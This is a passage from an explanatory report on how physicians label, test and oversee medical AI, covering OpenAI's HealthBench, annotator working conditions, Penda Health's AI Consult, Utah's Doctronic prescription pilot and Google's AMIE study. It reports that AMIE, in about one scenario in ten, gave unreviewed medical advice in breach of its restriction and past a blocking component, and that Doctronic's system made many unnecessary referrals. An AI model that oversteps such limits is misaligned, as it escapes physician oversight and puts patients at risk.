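GPT-5.4 scored almost 11 points higher inside the clinicians' product, which has its own medical search, than it did alone. That gain is more than twice its lead over the physicians when it ran alone. The Decoder says it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. But if the physicians' attempts to expose weaknesses were made against OpenAI's own models, they may have made the test unfairly hard for OpenAI.

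Before releasing its product for clinicians, OpenAI had physicians try it in their everyday work. The physicians rated 99.6 percent of responses in 6,924 conversations safe and accurate. If they rated one response per conversation, about 28 responses did not meet that standard. At that rate, a service that answered 10,000 questions a day would give 40 unsatisfactory answers. Clinicians can catch some of these themselves, so the figure doesn't apply to a product for patients.

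The June 2026 comparison is more persuasive in one respect, because physicians judged the answers directly. One group of physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations without using AI, and a separate panel compared them with answers from several models. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on every criterion OpenAI reports, including accuracy. It also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed. OpenAI doesn't say how often the reviewers agreed or whether they knew which answers came from a model.

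If these results hold up, they weaken the case for asking physicians to write example answers. With DPO, the quality of the chosen response matters most, and a current model may write a better one than a physician. Physicians could still be needed for the different skill of spotting the model's remaining mistakes.

### When one company builds the product and the test

OpenAI built the model, ChatGPT Health and both versions of HealthBench. A company spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that many of the physicians behind ChatGPT Health had also worked on HealthBench (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*). If those physicians share a blind spot, it could affect both the product and the test, and the HealthBench score wouldn't reveal it.

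OpenAI has made HealthBench Professional public, so others can check it. It also points to outside evaluations, including one from Stanford, in which its models rank near the top. This gives some reassurance about how models rank, but less about how often they give dangerous answers. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported on a study that found OpenAI's consumer health chatbot often underestimated serious conditions. The chatbot advised a user with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency room. OpenAI changes its models often, so the study may not describe the current version.

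Companies can also report how much errors have fallen without saying how common they still are. OpenAI runs automatic monitors on health conversations, which amount to billions of messages a week. In June, it reported that the share of responses with a possible factual error had fallen by 71 percent in two months, but didn't give the share itself. If the share had fallen from 1 percent to 0.29 percent, a billion responses would still include 2.9 million flagged ones. The monitors may also miss errors or flag correct statements.

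Readers also cannot tell from a company's account what its panel changed. GPT-5.5 Instant differs from earlier models in much more than physicians' feedback, and OpenAI credits both better models and physicians' work. Separating the two effects would require comparing the model with a version trained without the physicians' contribution.

OpenAI says physicians define good answers, find failures and test products. It doesn't say whether they can delay a release or have a model withdrawn. The panel therefore provides some domain oversight, including setting standards and widening coverage, but the decision to stop the system may rest entirely with the company.

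### Microsoft and Meta

Other large developers give less detail. Microsoft AI's *Introducing Copilot Health* describes an internal clinical team and an external panel of more than 230 physicians from over 24 countries, who contribute expertise and safety feedback. In *Our values in operation*, Microsoft AI refers to "hundreds of clinicians and external reviewers" and to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. A company can meet this standard without showing that its model's medical answers are correct.

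Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports in a single sentence that more than 1,000 physicians helped curate training data. That is nearly four times the size of OpenAI's panel, but Meta doesn't say what the physicians did or how much each contributed. If each had labeled three preference pairs, the total would be about 3,000. Panel size is therefore a poor measure of how much expert judgment went into a model.

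### A smaller developer's claim

Omada Health, an American health coaching company, used a much smaller dataset for a feature that teaches people about nutrition. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Omada Health scaled patient care by fine-tuning Llama models* reports that the initial training used 1,000 question-answer pairs, which Omada created from research papers, guidelines from medical societies and its own care protocols. Terry Miller, a vice president at Omada, called the result "an AI solution that aligns with our values of evidence-based, personalized care."

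This case differs somewhat from the imagined developer's. The model learned by imitating example answers, not from experts' choices between responses. Miller's claim was about the company's values, which is weaker than claiming that the model shares clinicians' judgment. Miller also described the AI as helping Omada's health coaches, not replacing them.

Even so, 1,000 examples based on protocols can't show that the model gives good advice when a protocol doesn't fit, such as for someone with both diabetes and an eating disorder. Whether it does depends on who reviews the model's answers, which answers they see, and what happens when they find a mistake. Assessing a similar claim requires those details as well as the number of training examples.

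Researchers who train models on small datasets also differ in how much expert review they arrange afterward. For example, the Icelandic legal summary project and Bhujel's medical chatbot project both used professional material in training. An attorney ranked the legal summaries, but no clinician judged the chatbot's answers.

### How working conditions shape labels

Company announcements rarely describe what the labeling work is like. Yicai's August 2026 article *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (roughly, "The doctors who train AI models can't keep going") is based on interviews with three people with medical training who had done this work in China. All three had left their jobs and spoke under pseudonyms. Their accounts can't establish how common their experiences are, but they describe ways a label can differ from an expert's best judgment.

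A worker called Zhong Sheng spent three years in Hangzhou extracting diagnoses, drugs and outcomes from hospital records to train a system that suggested treatments. The daily target rose from 150 patients to 280, and by the end even 300 wasn't enough for full performance pay. A new patient's records took two or three minutes, so 300 new patients would take 10 to 15 hours. Records for patients with long illnesses could take 20 minutes each.

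Zhong had a three-year medical diploma and a year's experience at a rural clinic, but apparently no physician's license, since Zhong told Yicai of plans to take the licensing exam. A developer could truthfully say that medically trained staff produced such labels, but buyers of the data might imagine someone more senior.

Zhou Yan, who had a master's degree in neurosurgery, spent two months scoring a large internet company's health assistant. Two people scored each conversation and then had to agree on a score, which a team leader reviewed. Zhou liked this system because the company encouraged reviewers to argue for their views. Having two reviewers can also catch mistakes that one would miss. However, if the dataset includes only the agreed score, later users can't tell which conversations the reviewers disagreed about.

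Reviewers also had an unwritten rule not to give full marks too often. If they did, the team leader sent the work back, so they looked for faults even in very good answers. Zhou said they deliberately made the model appear to improve slowly without ever being good enough. Labels produced this way would teach a model to avoid harmless features of good answers and would make the scores a poor measure of progress.

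Lin Jing, a dermatologist with more than 20 years' experience, worked part-time for a company developing a tool to diagnose skin conditions. Lin's job was to name the likely disease from a single photograph, with no other information about the patient. At first the doctors had no common standard. Some wrote detailed diagnoses, others wrote very short ones, and they used different names for the same disease. Reconciling the answers took so long that Lin often worked two or three hours for one hour's pay, and left after two weeks.

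When the company invited Lin back some months later, it had introduced training to make the doctors work more uniformly. The person in charge told them not to give very unlikely diagnoses. Lin would normally have listed rare diseases too, because a photograph alone can't rule them out. Lin suspected that the company wanted to avoid the disputes and rework that an unusual diagnosis would cause, and turned down the job.

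The instruction may be reasonable for a tool that handles common rashes. But it would remove rare diseases from the labels even when they appear in the photographs, and buying more labels from the same company wouldn't restore them. The doctors would also agree more often, so a developer who checked only inter-rater reliability might conclude that the data had improved.

### What researchers report about annotators

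Published datasets don't always include enough information to detect such problems. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how research papers on language technology describe human annotation, covering 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

| What the paper reported | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
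| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

The figure of 86.5 percent means that papers usually stated what kind of expertise the annotators had, not that the annotators were experts. A paper that describes its annotators as untrained crowdworkers also counts as reporting their expertise. The much lower figures for training and guidelines matter more here, because a developer may learn from a dataset's description that dermatologists labeled the photographs but not that they were told to leave out rare diseases.

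Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that papers gave less detail when people were evaluating a model than when they were creating a dataset. Reporting did not clearly improve right after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. The study only included papers that mentioned annotation in the title or abstract, so the true reporting rates may be lower. The language model used to extract the details agreed with the study's final labels about as well as two human readers agreed with each other, but expertise was one of the harder details to classify. Researchers may also have taken steps that their papers didn't report.

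### Why checking annotators takes so many labels

Without good records, a developer can have a trusted expert relabel some of an annotator's pairs and see how often they agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this takes so much work. In their model, an annotator considers a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If careful choices match the expert's with probability $a$, and guesses match half the time, then

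$$P(\text{agree}) = \eta\,a + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

Suppose a developer wants to tell an annotator who is always careful from one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs, with a 5 percent risk of error either way. The formula gives these approximate numbers of checks:

| Agreement if always careful | Agreement if guessing on a fifth | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 1,500 |
| 80% | 74% | 530 |
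| 90% | 82% | 200 |
| 95% | 86% | 110 |

When experts agree with each other about 70 percent of the time, as the physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study did, a careless annotator's labels look almost the same as a careful one's. To tell them apart, the developer would have to check 1,500 pairs per annotator. If three physicians had each labeled 1,000 of the 3,000 pairs, even relabeling every pair wouldn't provide enough checks for each physician.

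Using more information than simple agreement can reduce the number of checks needed. Liu and colleagues calculated the best result any test could achieve on four public preference sets, even if the checker knew how opinion was divided on every pair. On three sets, reducing errors to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 checks per annotator. The fourth took fewer because one response was usually clearly better. The researchers point out that a company with enough money for these checks could hire experts to label the pairs instead, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

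They propose showing annotators some pairs twice and measuring how often they repeat their own choices. The same formula applies, with $a$ now meaning a careful annotator's consistency. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95 percent of the time, about 110 repeated pairs are enough, and no second expert is needed. Careful experts may be much less consistent on difficult medical questions. The test also measures care rather than competence, since someone who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score.

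A developer can use the results to set pay. Liu and colleagues use a model to evaluate payment schemes by how much the company loses because it can't observe the annotator's effort directly. When pay rises in proportion to measured agreement, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks. With an all-or-nothing bonus, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would cut the loss by a factor of 100 under proportional pay and about 14 under the bonus. Neither scheme resembles the quotas Zhong described, which rewarded speed.

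A developer who reuses an old preference set usually can't ask the original annotators to label pairs again. Unless the original labeling included repeated pairs, the developer has to pay a qualified person to relabel hundreds of pairs for each annotator, which is possible only if the file records who labeled each pair.

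## Field trials and rules for expert oversight of deployed systems

Relabeling an old preference set shows how experts judged old responses, but not what happens once patients and staff start using the model. The state of Utah and clinics in Nairobi have put language models into routine care and recorded what experts did afterward, and Google has tested physician oversight with actors playing patients. All three cases allow some comparison with what a fixed set of labels could have done.

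### Adjusting an AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's work by reading their notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician makes every decision, and Penda's quality team oversees the AI.

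Penda's team guided the model with a prompt rather than fine-tuning it, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The prompt included a summary of clinical guidelines and a few examples of what warrants each alert color. These examples work like a very small labeled set, and the team kept revising them. In early tests, the model gave too many red alerts for missing details in a patient's history. It was reasonable to ask for these details, but collecting them would have changed the clinicians' routine too much, so the team relaxed the threshold while keeping red alerts for missing vital signs. After launch, clinicians' feedback helped the team stop the model from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't do.

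Some of the worst problems came from the timing of alerts, not the quality of the advice. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that alerts arrived late because so many people were using the system at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when an alert was little use.

Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. During the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts did only slightly better than clinicians who couldn't. Penda's reviewers found that most of the ignored alerts were good, so the company began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest.

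Labels collected in advance could have helped set the thresholds, but they couldn't have revealed that clinicians were ignoring good advice or receiving it too late.

### What the tool changed

Penda had randomly given half its clinicians access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated 5,666 visits chosen at random from almost 40,000. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 percent, which could be due to chance. Clinicians also had more practice by the main period, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

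Judging from the reported reductions, physicians still found a treatment error in about 49 percent of visits with the tool, compared with about 57 percent without it. Even when the AI's last check of the treatment was green, physicians found an error in 34 percent of cases. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed poorly on whether it contained an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

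Michigan Public (2026) reports a case that shows how AI Consult and a clinician can work together. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find something she would have missed on any other day, though the tool couldn't have listened to the child's heart itself.

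### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of whether patients recover better when their clinicians have the tool. The trial included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at the same clinics. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

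The trial didn't show a benefit to patients, though it can't rule out a modest one. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would probably have taken more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers did find that clinicians with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them:

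| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had fully followed only 195 alerts, so in at least 521 of the unjustified cases they had rejected some or all of the advice. These results count against the assumption that a system is safer when a human makes the final decision. Clinicians would have acted on 42 pieces of poor advice if they had followed every alert, and missed 918 pieces of good advice if they had ignored every alert.

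The clinicians worked under time pressure, with a median visit of 11 minutes, and the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. Penda's earlier coaching suggests that such conditions affect how often people follow good advice.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, an AI system makes the first decision on some prescription renewals and physicians check it. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. For $4, patients can ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew one of about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The system asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms and other medicines, then either recommends renewal or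 refers the patient to a physician. It isn't allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
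| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that in the first phase physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, whereas the draft agreement specifies 250 patients in total. But 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. A review of that size could reveal problems in how the system takes a history, but it would provide almost no evidence about most individual drugs.

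Reaching 250 does not automatically move the pilot to its second phase. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that the system must first show consistent safety. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months.

### What Utah's reviewers found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. In 97 percent of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

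Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Doctronic has publicly described this as 97 percent agreement with human doctors. The better measure is 91 percent, because a second opinion that a company seeks only when the first is unfavorable can raise the score but not lower it. To make the comparison fair, Doctronic could also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician.

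The second opinions contain useful information. Second physicians shared about a third of the first physicians' doubts (3 of the 9 percentage points), but would have shared only about 9 percent if those doubts had been random. Some of those renewals therefore probably had a real problem.

Both physicians also relied on information that the AI had gathered. Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a warning in May 2026 from the chair, Alan Smith, that patients may leave out part of their medical history, on purpose or by accident. If a patient forgets to mention a blood test that showed kidney damage, the AI and two careful physicians could all approve the same unsafe renewal. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for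 the board, lists improvements that include stricter requirements on records and the removal of one drug from the pilot.

The system was also sometimes too cautious. Physicians considered 31 percent of its clinical referrals unnecessary, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. The company can use the physicians' labels to guide that change, but those labels cover the system's behavior before the change. A looser system will approve cases that the old one referred, including some it shouldn't, and someone has to review those new approvals.

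Such mistakes would be harder to find in phase three, because physicians would review only a 5 to 10 percent sample and never see 90 to 95 percent of wrong renewals. The agreement also requires a quarterly analysis of referred cases, but this would leave out wrongly approved renewals, which the AI did not refer. Pharmacists can still question any renewal, and patients can ask for a physician.

The pilot remains fairly small. According to Nonalgorithmic, the public radio station KUER reported that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. The 72 percent recommended for renewal in the first five months is therefore probably a share of only the requests that reached a clinical decision.

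### Who can stop the system

The physicians who objected to Utah's pilot didn't have the power to stop it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for immediate suspension. The board only advises the Department of Commerce, which refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state's AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

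This division can be defended because a licensing board may be too protective of its own profession, and the AI office consulted medical specialists before launch. The state and the board have also set up a joint working group, and the office has started an independent review of Doctronic's data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. It also reports that outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

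Utah is nevertheless expanding the experiment. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes new projects in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. As more pilots begin, the state will need more people who can judge them. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help assess about 40 proposals.

A good preference set might be enough for many routine renewals, since these follow established guidelines. But it couldn't have replaced people in asking for better records, taking a drug off the list or suspending the pilot, because those decisions require both knowledge and authority.

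### When the right answer changes

A label that was correct when a physician gave it can become wrong within a few years. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, recommended low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at raised risk of a first heart attack or stroke. For people in their sixties at similar risk, it left the choice to patients and their doctors. In 2022, after newer evidence showed a smaller benefit relative to the risk of bleeding, it advised people aged 60 or over not to start aspirin for this purpose.

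Suppose the imagined developer's physicians labeled their pairs in 2019. Four of the prompts might have aged as follows:

| Patient's question | Answer preferred in 2019 | Status after the 2022 change |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm 62 with high blood pressure but no heart disease. Should I start aspirin?" | Consider it after weighing the risk of bleeding | Wrong, since the panel now advises against starting |
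| "I'm 55 and at raised risk. Should I start?" | Yes, if you aren't prone to bleeding | Too strong, since the panel now leaves this to individual choice |
| "I'm 62 and had a heart attack last year. Should I keep taking it?" | Yes, unless your doctor tells you to stop | Unaffected, because the advice covers only people without heart disease |
| "I'm 70 with no heart disease and have taken it for years. Should I stop?" | Keep taking it | Needs a physician's judgment, because the new advice is mainly about starting |

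The developer could find all four pairs by searching for "aspirin". But deleting them all would discard a correct pair, and reversing them all would teach the model to tell a heart attack patient to stop a useful drug. Sorting them requires someone who understands what the guideline covers.

The developer's own tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the held-back pairs also date from 2019 and a model would lose a point for giving the 62-year-old the current advice. Reusing the pairs on a newer model could even make its advice worse. The new model's original training may have included the 2022 guideline, and DPO on the old pairs would push it back toward the earlier answer. A developer could measure this by asking such questions before and after DPO, but would need someone who knows which questions to ask.

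People who use the model may notice the mistake first. A pharmacist might question the advice, or a patient's own doctor might contradict it. A physician who reviews a sample of current answers could also catch it, if the sample includes the question and the physician has kept up with the guideline. The model will keep giving the old answer unless these people have a way to report the mistake and someone acts on the report.

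Most medical advice doesn't change this way in a given year, so most pairs arguably remain useful. The developer could also put current guidelines in the prompt, as Penda does, which is much faster than collecting new pairs. But somebody still has to update the guidelines and check that the model follows them when they conflict with its training.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for data quality and human oversight in high-risk systems. Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Organizations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with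 the necessary competence, training and authority.

Physicians' labels could help a developer meet the first duty, but they don't remove the second. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules were to start in August 2026 for many high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a developer needs to check which dates now apply.

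In the United States, the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices seek advance approval for planned changes. Its guidance, finalized in December 2024, calls for a plan that describes the changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can retrain its model within those limits without a new application. In separate draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends monitoring a device's performance after release.

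These plans come closest to letting earlier expert judgment replace later review, because experts can agree on the tests before anyone builds the new version. The company must still run those tests for each new version, and it may need to go back to the FDA if a change falls outside the plan.

US rules don't always require a clinician to check each result. In 2018, the FDA authorized a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs without a clinician interpreting them, after a study of the system's performance in 900 patients. This is an important precedent for developers who want less human review, but the evidence came from new patients, not from the quality of the training labels.

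None of these rules allows developers to substitute expert-labeled training data for oversight or testing. However, the rules may not cover every product that gives medical advice, because coverage depends largely on what the developer says the product is for. A government can also waive its own rules for an experiment and replace them with a contract, as Utah did.

### When physicians' review doesn't help

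A rule can require expert review without making the review useful. Among the three cases, the best test of this is a study of AMIE, Google's medical conversation system. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios but wasn't allowed to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. Instead, it drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could edit both before deciding whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

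Two groups of clinicians, one of early-career physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians didn't know whether a person or AMIE had done each interview.

AMIE did better than either human group at asking about warning signs and suggesting diagnoses. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 82 percent of scenarios, compared with 53 and 63 percent for the two groups. But in about one scenario in ten, it broke its restriction by giving individual medical advice that no physician had reviewed, even though a second AI component was supposed to block such advice. A rule that depends on review therefore needs its own checks.

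The reviewing physicians approved 93 percent of AMIE's messages, in some cases after editing them. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after the edits and found that the edits improved them in 4 of the 60 scenarios, made them worse in 13 and left the rest about the same. The reviewers' edits tended to improve the diagnoses of the human groups, who were weaker than AMIE.

Review also helped in ways these figures don't measure. The reviewing physicians often added advice to seek more urgent care, and sometimes removed invented details. They held back the message in 4 of the 60 scenarios. They also took about 40 percent less time than physicians in an earlier study needed for a full text consultation. But independent physicians rated the final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, mostly because the reviewers hadn't edited the notes well enough.

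Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't match existing practice and probably underestimates clinicians. The reviewers were using an unfamiliar tool, couldn't talk to the patient, and knew that nobody would be harmed. The AI was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and reviewers might have even less to improve with a newer one.

### Judging review by what it catches

Whether review helps depends on how often the AI is wrong and on what reviewers do to its right answers. Suppose a share $e$ of the AI's answers is wrong. Reviewers correct a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoil a share $w$ of the right ones. The change in the share of right answers is then

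$$\Delta = e\,c - (1-e)\,w$$

Review improves accuracy only if $w$ is below $ec/(1-e)$. If reviewers correct half of the AI's mistakes, the limits are:

| AI's error rate | Largest share of right answers that reviewers can spoil before review does net harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

A physician who spoils 2 percent of good answers would improve the first two systems and make the third worse. The same quality of review can therefore become harmful as models improve, which may have happened with AMIE.

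The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. If the mistakes that reviewers correct are on average ten times as harmful as the ones they introduce, reviewers can spoil ten times as many answers before review does net harm. A reviewer who makes many notes slightly worse but stops one patient from staying at home with a heart attack may be well worth having. A developer could limit the damage by letting reviewers freely block an answer or add a warning, but requiring a second opinion before they change a diagnosis.

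Human review may also get worse over time. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills, and cite an observational study that raised this concern about doctors who perform colonoscopies. A reviewer who approves nearly every answer for months gets little practice at finding mistakes, especially if the mistakes are rare.

The number of physicians who review a system, or of answers they approve, is a poor measure of how well they oversee it. A developer can measure oversight better by mixing answers with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and recording how many they catch, as well as how many good answers they make worse. Adding 100 answers with known errors would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors from one who catches 60 percent. The errors need to include dangerous omissions as well as obvious wrong doses,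 and some should appear at the end of a long shift, when a tired reviewer is most likely to approve answers without checking them.
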